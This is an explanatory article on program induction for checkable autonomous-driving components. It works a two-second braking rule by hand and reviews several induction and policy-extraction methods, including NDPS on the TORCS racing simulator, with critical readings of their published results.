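# Program induction for checkable components in learned autonomous-driving systems

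## What program induction is and why driving engineers want it

Program induction is the automatic search for a program, usually a short one, that reproduces given examples of behaviour. The examples can be spreadsheet cells filled in by hand, or moments from a recorded drive, each pairing what the driver saw with what the driver did. The output is source code or a set of explicit rules. Researchers have proposed the technique for autonomous driving because it could produce components that are learned from data, like neural networks, but that engineers can check against a written requirement, like ordinary code.

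### The driving pipeline and its learned replacement

For most of the past two decades, self-driving vehicles ran on a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical form. Perception turns camera images and laser returns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will be over the next several seconds. Planning produces a safe and comfortable path, and control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Many designs split planning into a decision step, which picks the manoeuvre (keep going, brake, change lane), and a path planner, which then works out the exact curve. The chain carries a symbolic state between perception and decision. This state describes the scene in named quantities, such as the gap in metres to the car ahead, instead of pixels. A vehicle's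 policy is the function that maps what it observes to what it does next.

Any of these modules can contain hand-written rules, learned components or a mixture. An engineer who writes a rule such as "if the light is red and the stop line is still ahead, stop" knows why each condition is there. A learned component is a function with adjustable numbers, usually the weights of a neural network, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match examples. The engineer chooses the network's shape and training data, but not the individual weights.

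*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as end-to-end when training optimises the entire mapping from driving inputs to an action or a motion plan. Such a system can still have separate parts. UniAD, an influential design, has recognisable parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but all of them are trained to improve the final plan. An engineer can therefore find an estimate of where the car ahead is going inside such a model, but not a rule for when to brake.

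The old chain had weaknesses. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that engineers could spend years adding special cases for the "long tail" of rare situations without covering them all. Guan and colleagues add that the modules fit together badly, since tuning a perception module for detection scores may improve something that planning hardly needs. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, shows how far the change can go. One neural network replaced thousands of lines of rule-based C++ code, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, and this removed the part of the system that a person could read.

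### Requirements are rules and weights are not

Requirements are still written as rules. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. A few months earlier, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted a provision from the draft that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. This rule applies to every situation the vehicle will meet, but the draft set no numerical thresholds, so turning the rule into something a computer could check would take a good deal of work.

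Yoav Hollander, a verification engineer who writes for the company Foretellix, argued in *Where Machine Learning meets rule-based verification* (2017) that regulators will always insist on human-written requirements of this kind. He says machine learning works from examples, and there is no easy way to give it an absolute rule. Hollander reports that penalising the system during training whenever it breaks a rule works poorly, partly because a training set filled with rare cases distorts behaviour in ordinary ones.

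An engineer also cannot tell whether the rule is there by inspecting the trained network. Foretellix's *Verification challenges of autonomous systems* (2015) reports that printing out the weights and studying them does not help much, and that attempts to convert them into readable rules had given approximate results that scaled badly. A single artificial neuron that signals "brake" when 2 × speed − gap is above zero is readable, because its two weights are a rule. But a driving network has millions of weights in many layers, and each one contributes to many decisions at once. No group of them corresponds to "keep your distance" in the way that a line of code does.

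This affects the kind of evidence an engineer can offer. Testing means running the system in chosen situations and observing the results, so it supports conclusions about those situations. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, define formal verification as using mathematical methods to establish whether a system satisfies its requirements. A proof obtained this way covers every situation within its stated assumptions, including those nobody thought of.

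For a very small system the two can be the same. If a braking function reads only a gap between 0 and 100 metres and a speed between 0 and 40 metres per second, each to the nearest tenth, there are about 400,000 combinations, and a computer can try them all. If the function also reads the position and speed of five other road users, with a hundred possible values for each of these ten quantities, the number of combinations grows by a factor of 10^20, and a computer can no longer try them all.

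Traditional formal methods assume that a system's design determines what the system does. Khlaaf and Ryan observe that this assumption fails for machine learning, where the design determines how the system learns but not what it will learn. Established safety practice has the same problem. It relies on system specification, verification and code analysis, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and a code analyst can learn very little from a table of weights. Under the new UN regulations, UN News reports, manufacturers are to demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and road trials. These are all forms of testing, so the regulations do not require manufacturers to solve this problem.

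### Examples, a policy language and a preference for short programs

Program induction tries to get around the problem by having the learning procedure produce a program. Hollander summarised the idea, in Foretellix's *Using program induction for verification* (2017), as looking for "the simplest program which matches some observations". Every such method needs observations, a preference for simplicity, and a language that the program may use, though Hollander's phrase leaves the language implicit.

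Each example pairs a situation with the action that a person or an existing system took in it. The policy language is a small, purpose-built programming language in which every candidate program must be written. Its primitives are its basic quantities and operations, such as "gap to the car ahead", "own speed", multiplication, comparison and if-then-else. The choice of primitives limits which programs the search can find. If the language has no primitive for the colour of a traffic light, no amount of data will produce a program that stops at red lights.

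Induced programs generalise because of the preference for short programs. A program that lists every example with its recorded answer fits any finite set of examples perfectly, but it is useless for new inputs. A short program is too small to hold such a list, so it has to exploit some regularity in the data.

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used all three inputs to obtain programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Their examples came from a neural network that could already drive. They narrowed the policy language further with a sketch, a grammar that fixes the general form of the answer and leaves holes for the search to fill. The search listed program templates with the numbers left blank, giving priority to shorter ones, and then looked for the numbers that made each template fit best.

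### A braking rule from four observations

We can do the same two steps by hand on a tiny case. A car follows another at the same speed. The drive log records the gap in metres, the speed in metres per second, and the driver's action at four moments. The policy language includes gap, speed, constants, arithmetic and comparisons.

The shortest candidates compare one quantity with a constant. "Brake if the gap is below c" fails because c must be above 30 for the rule to brake at 30 metres, but at most 20 for it to keep going at 20 metres. Reversing the comparison also fails, because a rule that brakes above some gap and brakes at 10 metres would also brake at 60, where the driver kept going. A rule using only speed fails too, because the driver both braked and kept going at 20 metres per second.

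The next template up, "brake if the gap is below k times the speed," uses both quantities. Each observation now puts a limit on k.

| Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Action | Condition on k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | keep | 60 ≥ 20k, so k ≤ 3 |
| 30 | 20 | brake | 30 < 20k, so k > 1.5 |
| 20 | 8 | keep | 20 ≥ 8k, so k ≤ 2.5 |
| 10 | 8 | brake | 10 < 8k, so k > 1.25 |

Every k above 1.5 and up to 2.5 satisfies all four conditions, so the data leave an interval of possible programs. These programs can behave differently. At 20 metres per second and a gap of 45 metres, the version with k = 2.5 brakes and the version with k = 2 does not. The natural pick is k = 2, the midpoint of the interval and the only whole number in it. The induced rule is therefore *brake if the gap is below 2 times the speed*.

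Since metres divided by metres per second gives seconds, k is a time, and the rule is the familiar advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers automated lane keeping, also calculates the minimum following distance as speed multiplied by a time gap, which rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h the regulation's minimum is 26.7 metres, whereas the induced rule brakes below 33.3 metres. These figures come from the original version of the regulation, and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

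The interval for k is only part of the ambiguity. "Brake if the gap is below the speed plus 11" also fits all four observations and is exactly as short as the induced rule. At 30 metres per second with a gap of 50 metres, the induced rule brakes and this one does not. More data would separate them. A policy language that forbids adding metres to metres per second would also separate them, but that restriction is chosen by the engineer, not learned from the driver. A third program, "brake if the gap is exactly 30 or exactly 10", fits as well, but it would not brake at 9 metres. Here the preference for short programs helps, because this program is longer than the other two and would grow with every new braking event on record.

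In *RobustFill*, a study of programs that transform spreadsheet text, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) describe agreement with the examples as necessary but not sufficient. The braking rule fits its examples but has no term for the speed of the car ahead, because that speed never differed from the follower's own. Four thousand observations of the same kind would not fill this gap in the data.

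Real records are also noisier than this. Suppose a fifth observation shows the driver braking at 60 metres and 20 metres per second, perhaps because of a dog at the roadside. No function of gap and speed can fit both this observation and the first, so the search must either tolerate a misfit or be given a new primitive. Requiring a program to fit every example can greatly reduce accuracy when some examples contain errors. When Devlin and colleagues put typing errors into their spreadsheet examples, a hand-engineered search method fell to 6% accuracy, while their neural program writer still reached 80%.

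### Relatives and a false friend

*Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) notes that "program induction" has competing definitions, and that one of them is nearly the opposite of the sense used so far. Under that definition, a system learns to mimic a program without ever returning one.

Program synthesis is the broadest term, covering the automatic construction of a program from any kind of specification. It is called induction when the specification is a set of examples, but the specification can also be a formula. For instance, a formula for the larger of two numbers x and y requires that the result equal x or y and be no smaller than either. From this formula alone, a synthesiser can return "if x ≤ y then y, else x" with a proof that the program is correct for all numbers. That is a much stronger result than a fit to a few examples, but somebody has to be able to write the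 formula. Devlin and colleagues remark that writing a formal specification is often harder than writing the program. In driving, for example, most people can show when they would brake, but few could define it.

Inductive logic programming is program induction with logic as the policy language. Given positive examples, negative examples and background facts, the system looks for rules that imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In the braking case, the two "brake" moments would be positive examples and the two "keep" moments negative. Symbolic regression looks for a formula that outputs a number, so it would be better suited to deciding how hard to brake than whether to brake. Foretellix mentions both as forerunners, citing Ehud Shapiro for inductive logic programming and a 2009 paper by Hod Lipson for symbolic regression.

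The term "neural program induction" can be misleading, because Devlin and colleagues use it for a network that sees the examples and a new input and produces the new output directly. Any program it has learned is latent in the network's internal numbers. They compared this design with a network that writes the program out, which they call "synthesis". The best program-writing network got every held-back answer right on 92% of 205 real spreadsheet tasks and beat a comparable latent model, though Devlin and colleagues stress that the ranking depends on how one measures. For driving, accuracy matters less than being able to check the program. A system can run an explicit program on the examples and, if it finds a mismatch, discard the program and search for another. It can't do this with a latent program. Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues (2016), in *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis*, point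 out another drawback, which is that what such a network has learned is hard to interpret or verify because a neural network still defines it. This kind of induction therefore doesn't help an engineer who wants to avoid unreadable weights.

### Reading a rule and proving something about it

Verma and colleagues list two separate benefits of an explicit program. The first is that people can read it. Their acceleration program for the simulated race car receives data from 29 sensors but uses only two, the car's position on the track and the engine speed. A reader can see that the other 27 have no influence on the pedal, which would be laborious to establish for a network. However, the program also contains constants such as 3.97 and 48.79, and a reader cannot tell from the program why they have those values.

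The second benefit is that a tool can prove things about the program. Suppose the braking rule must brake whenever the gap is below 1.6 times the speed. Speed is never negative, so any such gap is also below 2 times the speed, and the rule brakes. This proof covers all speeds and gaps, including the infinitely many combinations that no test will cover. An SMT solver, a tool that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be satisfied, reaches the same result by searching for a case that violates the requirement and establishing that none exists. If the requirement used 2.2 instead of 1.6, the solver would return a counterexample, such as a gap of 42 metres at 20 metres per second. Proving that braking when the rule requires it is enough to avoid hitting the car ahead is harder, since that also depends on the brakes, the road and the other driver.

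A program can be readable or formally verifiable without being both. The Weizmann Institute reported that researchers had applied formal verification to a machine-learned program of the US Federal Aviation Administration, though nobody can usefully read such a program. All the properties they checked held except one, which was later fixed. Hollander judged such proofs about networks promising but limited, and the same researchers described their next project, on an autonomous car, as several scales larger. Readable rules that a solver cannot check are easier to find. Everyone can read "brake if a pedestrian is about to step into the road", but a solver cannot use it until somebody defines "about to" in metres and seconds. If a neural network determines whether that condition holds, any proof about real pedestrians has to account for the network too.

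## Learning driving rules from recorded and labelled driving

Working out the two-second braking rule by hand took four observations and two templates. Real driving requires searching thousands of templates or more, using records that contain errors and come from drivers who disagree with each other. Some researchers grow a program one function at a time, some discard logical rules that contradict labelled examples, and some sample whole programs and adjust the sampling probabilities. The methods also differ in how much of the answer people supply in advance, which affects what the results mean at least as much as the search does.

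### Growing a program one function at a time

Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017), in *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction*, built the π-machine, which writes small programs in a LISP-like language from a single recording. They treat whatever produced the data as a transition system, which has a set of states, a set of actions with numerical parameters, and a function that gives the next state from the current state and action. A recording, or trace, is a list of state-action pairs. None of their tests involves a car, but the set-up would suit one. The state could hold the gap between two vehicles and their speeds, and the action could be accel(θ), where θ is an acceleration.

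Running a candidate program ρ over the trace produces a second list of actions. The error is the mismatch between the two lists:

L(ρ) = Σ σ_act(âₜ, aₜ) + σ_len(T′, T)

Here aₜ is the recorded action at time t, âₜ is the program's action, and T and T′ are the lengths of the two lists. The user chooses both error functions, σ_act and σ_len. When the actions were accelerations, Penkov and Ramamoorthy used the size of the difference between aₜ and âₜ for σ_act and set σ_len to zero.

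The search starts from an empty program. A program is a tree with functions at its branching points and constants or variables at its leaves, and each step replaces one leaf with a function call. In car-following, for example, accel(c) might become accel(k × speed difference), and a later step might add a term for the gap. Every function in the language has a known derivative, so the system can calculate how the error responds to each constant and adjust the constants by gradient descent. It also uses these derivatives to choose which leaf to expand, picking the one to which the error is most sensitive.

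New candidates go into a queue, and the system next takes the one with the lowest sum of error and complexity. Complexity counts 10 points per level of depth, 5 per free constant and 1 per variable, so an extra constant has to reduce the error by more than 5 to improve a program's place in the queue. The error is a total, not an average, so the same average misfit gives ten times the error in a recording ten times as long. The preference for short programs therefore weakens as the recording gets longer, and it also depends on the units of the action.

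Using only addition, subtraction and scaling, the π-machine found the correct law of motion for a simulated pendulum from one second of data. It took 18 rounds of about 0.6 seconds each. A mass on a spring took 146 rounds. There were about 17,000 possible programs of the relevant depth.

A harder test used a neural network that had learned to play the video game Pong. Penkov and Ramamoorthy recorded one game and supplied a detector that turned each frame into the positions of the ball and the two paddles. One of the best programs moved the paddle in proportion to its vertical distance from the ball. The top-ranked program gave slightly more weight to the paddle's position, which Penkov and Ramamoorthy interpret as damping. Over 100 games it averaged 11.1 points, compared with 18.9 for the network and 9.3 for human players. They think it scored lower than the network because the detector missed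 some of what the network had learned to detect.

In the last test, people stacked cubes in a simulated two-dimensional world, and the π-machine found a separate program for each of 300 demonstrations. One program contained a fitted offset of (−0.05, 1.17), which amounts to a definition of "above". A driving policy, however, would have to be a single program that covers many drives.

### Discarding rules that labelled scenes contradict

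In *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah (2025) apply inductive logic programming to motorway driving. They divide the area around the car into eight sectors: front, back, left, right and the four diagonals. For each sector, true-or-false conditions record whether a vehicle occupies it and whether that vehicle is faster, slower or within 5 km/h of the car's speed. Two more record whether there is a lane to the left and whether there is one to the right. The conditions have to be true or false because the learning program, Popper, cannot work directly with continuous numbers.

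People then labelled about 1,024 scenes for each rule. They labelled a lane change "fatal" if it would cause a serious crash and "risky" if it might endanger the passengers. They also labelled which side was more efficient for overtaking and whether the car should speed up, match the speed of the car ahead or brake.

The published procedure first keeps every candidate condition that covers at least one positive example. It then drops those that also cover a negative example, and refines the survivors by adding conditions. Popper runs this as a loop in which each failure narrows the search. Suppose it generates the rule that a right lane change is fatal whenever the front sector is busy. This rule flags many harmless scenes, and any looser version would flag them too, so Popper can discard all the looser versions without testing them.

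Sharifi and Fallah (2023), in an earlier version of the paper that says "unsafe" instead of "fatal", print the resulting rule for a right lane change:

`rlc_isUnsafe :- right_isBusy; not(right_isValid).`

The semicolon means "or", so the change is unsafe if a vehicle occupies the right sector or there is no lane there. In the rule for preferring a left lane change, the commas mean "and":

`llc_isBetter :- front_isBusy, not(left_isBusy), not(frontLeft_isBusy).`

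This rule has no condition on speed, so a car ahead that is pulling away triggers it as well.

All ten learned rules agreed with every label, and the slowest took about four seconds to find. The label counts make this less surprising. Of the 1,024 scenes for the fatal right lane change, 768 are positive. This is exactly the three-quarters share one gets by listing every combination of "busy" and "valid" equally often and applying the learned rule. The left-overtaking rule has three conditions, and exactly one eighth of its scenes (128) are positive. It seems that the labellers already had these rules in mind and applied them without exception. If so, Popper recovered the labellers' own rules from constructed scenes and discovered nothing about how motorway drivers behave.

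People also wrote much of the system around the learned rules. Hand-written logic removes fatal actions, keeps risky ones as a last resort and ranks the rest. Three hand-written formulas calculate acceleration, and the learned rules only choose among them. The safe-distance condition uses a fixed threshold of 15 metres, which a car at 110 km/h covers in half a second.

Since the rules are explicit, a reader can also find a gap in them. The braking rule applies only if the car ahead is closer than 15 metres and more than 5 km/h slower. If that car is 10 metres ahead and 4 km/h slower, none of the three learned speed rules applies, though the framework's supplementary rules might cover this case.

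Sharifi and colleagues tested the rules by placing a simulated car among traffic recorded by drone on German motorways (the highD dataset) and traffic recorded on American freeways (NGSim). Each highD test used 100 runs over a 2,100-metre stretch. The neural baselines had trained only on traffic moving from left to right. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

| Policy | highD, left to right | highD, right to left | NGSim |
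|---|---|---|---|
| Network that copies drivers' actions | 88% | 84% | not reported |
| Network that predicts a spread of actions | 88% | 86% | not reported |
| Network trained against a discriminator | 46% | 36% | not reported |
| Induced rules | 100% | 98% | 96% |

The rules were clearly safer, but the comparison was uneven. The plain copying network received its own speed and the positions of the eight surrounding vehicles. According to the published description, it did not receive the other vehicles' speeds or whether a neighbouring lane existed, and the rules used both. The labellers had also stated outright that a car should not steer into an occupied lane, while the network had to learn this from 160,000 recorded moments. The results are good evidence that explicit safety knowledge prevents collisions, but much weaker evidence that logical learning beats neural learning given the same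 information. The recorded vehicles also could not react to the simulated car, and Sharifi and colleagues say that many of the NGSim collisions came from behind.

### Sampling programs and training them against a discriminator

The π-machine uses gradients to tune constants but still builds and tests structures one after another. *Neuro-Symbolic Program Search for Autonomous Driving Decision Module Design* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients to learn the structure as well. Its program is a row of 12 cells, each of which can hold one of 12 operations. Some operations are numerical, and others test whether the car is catching up with the car ahead, following it or decelerating. A fixed operation before the first cell filters the inputs, which include waypoints along the lane and the positions, speeds and accelerations of the six nearest vehicles within 70 metres. Another fixed operation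 after the last cell outputs a target speed and a target waypoint for a conventional planner and controller to follow.

Each cell has a probability for each of its operations. In every round, the system draws one operation per cell to form a complete program that can drive in the simulator CARLA. The system then raises the probability of the choices that helped and lowers the probability of the others. A choice between separate operations has no gradient, so Sun and colleagues estimate one by temporarily treating the choice as a smooth mixture. They update the numbers inside the program in the same round.

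They score the program with a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the human drivers' state-action pairs from the program's. The program improves by making the two harder to tell apart. This is useful when nobody can write down a formula for good driving, but the score measures only how closely the program resembles the human drivers. The third baseline in Sharifi and colleagues' comparison trains the same way, with a neural network in place of the program.

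Two of the learned numbers are easy-to-interpret distance coefficients that mark the boundaries between decelerating, following and catching up. Engineers had set them by hand to 1.5 and 2.0, and the search arrived at 1.87 and 2.16. The learned program starts decelerating at a coefficient about 25% higher, and its band for ordinary following is 0.29 wide instead of 0.5. Sun and colleagues consider the change reasonable and report lower acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) than with the neural or hand-written alternatives.

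The collision rates are much less encouraging, and even the lowest, 4%, would be far too high for a real car. One program, trained on three scenarios together, collided in 2 of 50 car-following trials (4%), 6 of 50 crossroad merges (12%) and 5 of 50 roundabout merges (10%). It also collided in 10 of 50 left turns at a crossroad (20%), a scenario it had not trained on. With so few trials, the true rate for the left turn could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, so the increase over the crossroad merge might be chance. Raising the roundabout speed from the 21 and 25 km/h used in training to 35 km/h produced one additional collision in 50 trials.

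### Car-following formulas from recorded traffic

Two projects from 2026 address a narrower problem with much more data. They look for one formula for the acceleration of a car that follows another. Traffic researchers have written such formulas by hand for decades and used recordings only to set the constants. Both projects use symbolic regression to find the form of the formula as well as its constants.

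Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, used 4.8 million moments from 3,060 drivers on two Californian freeways. Their program tried more than 10,000 combinations of gap, speeds and a few mathematical functions, calculated the best coefficients for each, and ranked them on drivers whom it had set aside. The best two-term formula was:

acceleration = −0.468 + 1.266 × tanh(Δv) + 0.194 × (gap ÷ speed)

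Δv is the leader's speed minus the follower's, and tanh is a function that levels off at −1 and 1. At equal speeds, the acceleration is zero when the gap divided by speed is 2.4 seconds, close to the two-second rule. The formula explains 29% of the variation in acceleration, compared with 4.5% for a purely linear one. On city streets, where junctions and signals dominate, it explains only 2%.

The formula also limits braking to about 1.73 metres per second squared, because tanh never falls below −1 and the last term is never negative. A car approaching a stationary queue at 20 metres per second would need at least 115 metres to stop. About 97% of the observations came from congested traffic, so the data may have contained little hard braking from high speed.

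Abassi and colleagues then used their formulas to drive simulated followers behind recorded leaders for up to 30 seconds. Followers using the two-term formula crashed in 3.5% of runs. A longer version, with terms for speed range, driving style and time to collision, fitted the set-aside drivers slightly better, explaining 30.9% of the variation instead of 28.6%. But followers using it crashed in 44.5% of runs, more often than a car that held its speed (34.4%).

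Abassi and colleagues attribute the crashes to the formula's purpose: it predicts a driver's smoothed acceleration 0.8 seconds later, so it describes driving and is not fit to control a car. Another possible cause is the term added for time to collision, 3.197 − 3.223 × tanh(time to collision), which is positive when the time to collision is below about 2.7 seconds. Half a second before impact, this term adds 1.7 metres per second squared of forward acceleration, about equal to the strongest braking the two-term formula can produce. When Abassi and colleagues added a hand-written override that brakes if the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, the crash rate fell to 2.5%. An engineer can spot the problem by reading the formula, but not from its score on recorded accelerations, which had improved.

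Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following laws from multi-source trajectory data*, made simulated driving part of the selection. An AI agent proposes formulas based on traffic theory and on the conditions in which the current best formula does poorly. A separate evolutionary search generates others by mutating and recombining existing ones. Each candidate must have consistent units and respond in the right direction, and it must then reproduce recorded drives without too many collisions. The term tanh(Δv) would fail the check on units as it stands, because it takes a speed where a pure number belongs. The search settled on:

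acceleration = λ × [V(s) − v] + k × (v ÷ s) × (1 + s₀ ÷ s) × Δv

Here, s is the gap, v is the follower's speed and s₀ is the gap at a standstill. V(s) is the speed that suits the gap, and it rises towards the driver's desired speed as the gap grows. The first term moves the car towards that speed, and the second adjusts for the speed difference. Halving the gap more than doubles the second term, so this formula has no ceiling on braking like the one in NOVA.

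Without the checks that people imposed, the search produced a formula that is undefined when both cars travel at the same speed. Its average error in the gap on one Californian freeway was 8.75 metres, compared with 1.27 metres for the full method. But Xu and colleagues obtained both figures by fitting the constants separately to each drive and scoring the formula on that same drive. With one set of constants for the whole freeway, the full method's error was 4.80 metres, compared with 5.16 metres for the best older formula. On recordings from Waymo's vehicles, an older formula did slightly better. Xu and colleagues leave prediction of unseen drives to future work.

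### What people supplied and what the search found

| System | Supplied by people | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Penkov and Ramamoorthy | Detectors for the variables, three arithmetic functions, error measure | Program structure and constants |
| Sharifi and colleagues | Sectors, conditions, thresholds, labels, priorities, acceleration formulas | Which conditions belong in each of ten rules |
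| Sun and colleagues | Driving operations, number of cells, demonstrations, planner and controller | One operation per cell, two distance coefficients |
| Abassi and colleagues | Basic quantities and functions, limit on complexity, smoothing method | Terms and coefficients |
| Xu and colleagues | Basic quantities and functions, traffic theory, physical checks, scoring weights | Form of the equation and its constants |

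All of these searches started from positions and speeds that a detector, a simulator or a finished dataset had already provided, so none of them learned perception. The amount of driving knowledge in the middle column varies widely. Abassi and colleagues supplied little beyond speeds, gaps and general mathematics for their two-term formula, while the labels in Symbolic Imitation Learning nearly contain the rules.

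### Wrong labels and drivers who disagree

In the π-machine, a few odd actions should have little effect on the constants, because the error grows in proportion to the difference between the program's action and the recorded one, not to the square of that difference. The program's structure is more vulnerable because the system stops running a candidate when an action's error exceeds a threshold, so one unexplained braking action could prevent every short program from matching the trace. Penkov and Ramamoorthy report no test with added noise.

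Popper probably kept finding the right rules when Sharifi and colleagues flipped between 2% and 20% of the labels at random, even though a single mislabelled negative scene can eliminate a correct rule under the published procedure. They concluded from the falling scores that their method depends heavily on clean labels, but the scores probably fell because the labels used for scoring were wrong. For the right-overtaking rule, 32 of 1,024 scenes are positive. Flipping 5% of the labels turns about 50 negative scenes positive and about 2 positive scenes negative. The correct rule would then cover only 30 of the 80 scenes labelled positive, or 38%, the figure they report. At 20% noise the same calculation gives 11%, and they report 12%. The other rules follow the same pattern.

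Repeated labelling mistakes are harder to handle than random ones. If a labeller makes the same mistake in every similar scene, the search will learn the mistake and still score 100%.

Sun and colleagues found that their program accelerated more gently than the human demonstrators in some scenarios. They attribute this to the program's structure and constants correcting human errors. This is plausible, since a program with few adjustable numbers cannot reproduce every small pedal movement. But it would smooth out a rare, deliberate manoeuvre for the same reason, and the discriminator has no information that distinguishes such a manoeuvre from an error.

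Recorded trajectories also contain measurement noise. In the Californian data, positions jitter by about 10 centimetres. Calculating acceleration from these positions produces spikes of 20 metres per second squared, which no ordinary car can achieve, so Abassi and colleagues smoothed the data first. They repeated the search with different smoothing methods, prediction targets and groups of drivers. The tanh(Δv) term came first in all eight experiments, but in most of them the second term changed from gap divided by speed to 1 divided by speed. Part of the induced formula therefore depends on how the researchers prepared the data.

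Smoothing does not remove real differences between drivers. On the Waymo recordings, Xu and colleagues' formula had an average gap error of 0.52 metres with separate constants for each drive and 5.37 metres with shared ones. Some of this difference must be overfitting, but some probably reflects people who drive differently. When Abassi and colleagues added a measure of each driver's aggressiveness, the explained variation rose only from 31.3% to 31.6%. Sharifi and colleagues expect the same difficulty if they move from constructed scenes to real recordings, because personal preferences or knowledge missing from the data lead drivers to act differently in similar situations.

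## Extracting a program from a trained neural driver

An engineer can generate as many consistent examples as a program search needs by querying a trained neural network, which returns an action for any set of sensor readings and the same action whenever those readings recur. Researchers call a network used in this way an oracle. Recorded human drivers, by contrast, disagree with each other, and nobody can ask them what they would have done in a situation that never came up.

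The TORCS racing program that reads only two of its 29 sensors came from such a search. Verma and colleagues named the method Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS). Later methods mostly change one part of NDPS.

### Why searching on reward fails

The oracle learns to drive in a simulator by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward at every step, and training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward. In TORCS the reward depends on the car's speed, its angle to the track and its distance from the centre line. A simpler method would leave out the oracle, score each candidate program by its total reward and keep the best one.

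Searching for a program directly by its total reward works badly because small edits to the program change that reward erratically. Suppose a steering program multiplies the car's distance from the centre line by 0.97. Changing this constant to 0.90 might make no difference on the straights but put the car into the wall at the first sharp bend, so that it earns no reward for the rest of the lap. A program that mishandles only that bend then scores about as badly as one that mishandles every bend, so the search cannot use the reward to identify which program is nearly right.

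Verma and colleagues tried the search without an oracle on two tracks. On the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, it returned a program that took 2:07.09 to complete a lap, more than twice the network's time. On the harder track, Aalborg, the search found no program within the 12-hour limit that could complete the race.

With an oracle, the search can compare actions instead of laps. The distance between a program e and the network N is

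d(e) = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖

where h is a history of recent sensor readings and the sum runs over a stored set H of such histories. A mistake in one bend now adds to the total only for the moments spent in that bend, and the score still reflects how well the program does elsewhere.

### Neurally Directed Program Search, step by step

The search needs a simulator, a trained network and a sketch. For TORCS, the sketch builds programs from PID controllers, which are standard in engineering for keeping a quantity near a target. A PID controller adds three terms, which are proportional to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. A program can be a single controller or an if-then-else that chooses between controllers, with up to five nested ifs. Each condition compares a weighted sum of sensor readings with zero, and a program can join several conditions with "and" or "or".

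The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. The network drives one lap. The system stores the sensor readings at each step together with the network's action, and these pairs form the first version of H.
2. The system builds a pool of programs that imitate these pairs closely, drives each of them in the simulator and keeps the one with the highest reward. Verma and colleagues found that the final result depends heavily on this starting program.
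3. The current program drives a lap. The system records the readings along the way, queries the network for its action at each of them, and adds the new pairs to H.
4. The system generates variants of the current program. It replaces the constants with blanks, deletes some sub-expressions and regrows them by the rules of the sketch, trying shorter ones first. The results are program templates.
5. For each template, the system looks for the constants that minimise the distance d. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which estimates from the trials so far how the error depends on the constants and picks the next trial accordingly.
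6. The closest program becomes the current one and drives for reward. If the reward has gone up, the system returns to step 3. Otherwise it stops and outputs the previous program.

Imitation guides the search within each round, but reward decides when to stop.

Step 3 matters because a program that steers slightly wide soon reaches places where the network never went, and the network's own lap contains no examples of how to recover from there. The idea comes from DAgger, an earlier imitation-learning algorithm, and requires an oracle that can answer new queries, which a fixed set of human driving records cannot do.

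Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, compared two ways of training a decision tree to copy a driving network. In a simulated lane-keeping task, a tree that learned only from the network's drives scored −359, even with 256 leaves. A tree that also learned from its own drives scored 395 with 16 leaves. The network scored 478.

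### A throttle program with two targets

The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues published came from training on Aalborg. In ordinary notation it is:

```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001 then target = 0.44 else target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − RPM)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − RPM)
             + 48.79 × (previous RPM − current RPM)
```

RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. TrackPos is the car's position across the track, where 0 is the centre line and −1 and 1 are the edges. The program aims for a slightly higher engine speed on the centre line than off it.

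If the engine speed has been steady at 0.42, the error on the centre line is 0.02 and the output is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.08. At the same speed off the centre line, the error is −0.02 and the output is about −0.08, so the program eases off. The last term has a much larger effect. If the engine speed rises by 0.01 in one step, that term subtracts 0.49 from the output, which prevents the car from surging.

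On a track 10 metres wide, the centre band extends only 5 millimetres to each side, so a moving car probably spends almost all its time on the 0.40 branch. A version of the search that allowed no if statements still produced working programs, which were 6 seconds a lap slower on Aalborg and 0.04 seconds slower on CG-Speedway-1. NDPS is supposed to choose the program with fewer ifs when two lap times are within a second, so the search on CG-Speedway-1 presumably never compared the program with ifs to the one without.

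Neither sensor measures the road ahead, so the program cannot slow the car before a bend, and its target has to be low enough for the whole track. On the easier track, the search found the same structure with targets of 0.64 and 0.60. The matching steering programs are simpler, each a single PID controller that reads TrackPos and has a target of zero.

It isn't entirely clear how much of this the search discovered. The 2018 paper describes the target in the sketch as a known constant, which suggests people supplied it, but its 2019 successor describes the target as a learned parameter.

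### Racing results

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without if statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without an oracle | 2:07.09 | timeout |
| Search without the sketch | timeout | timeout |
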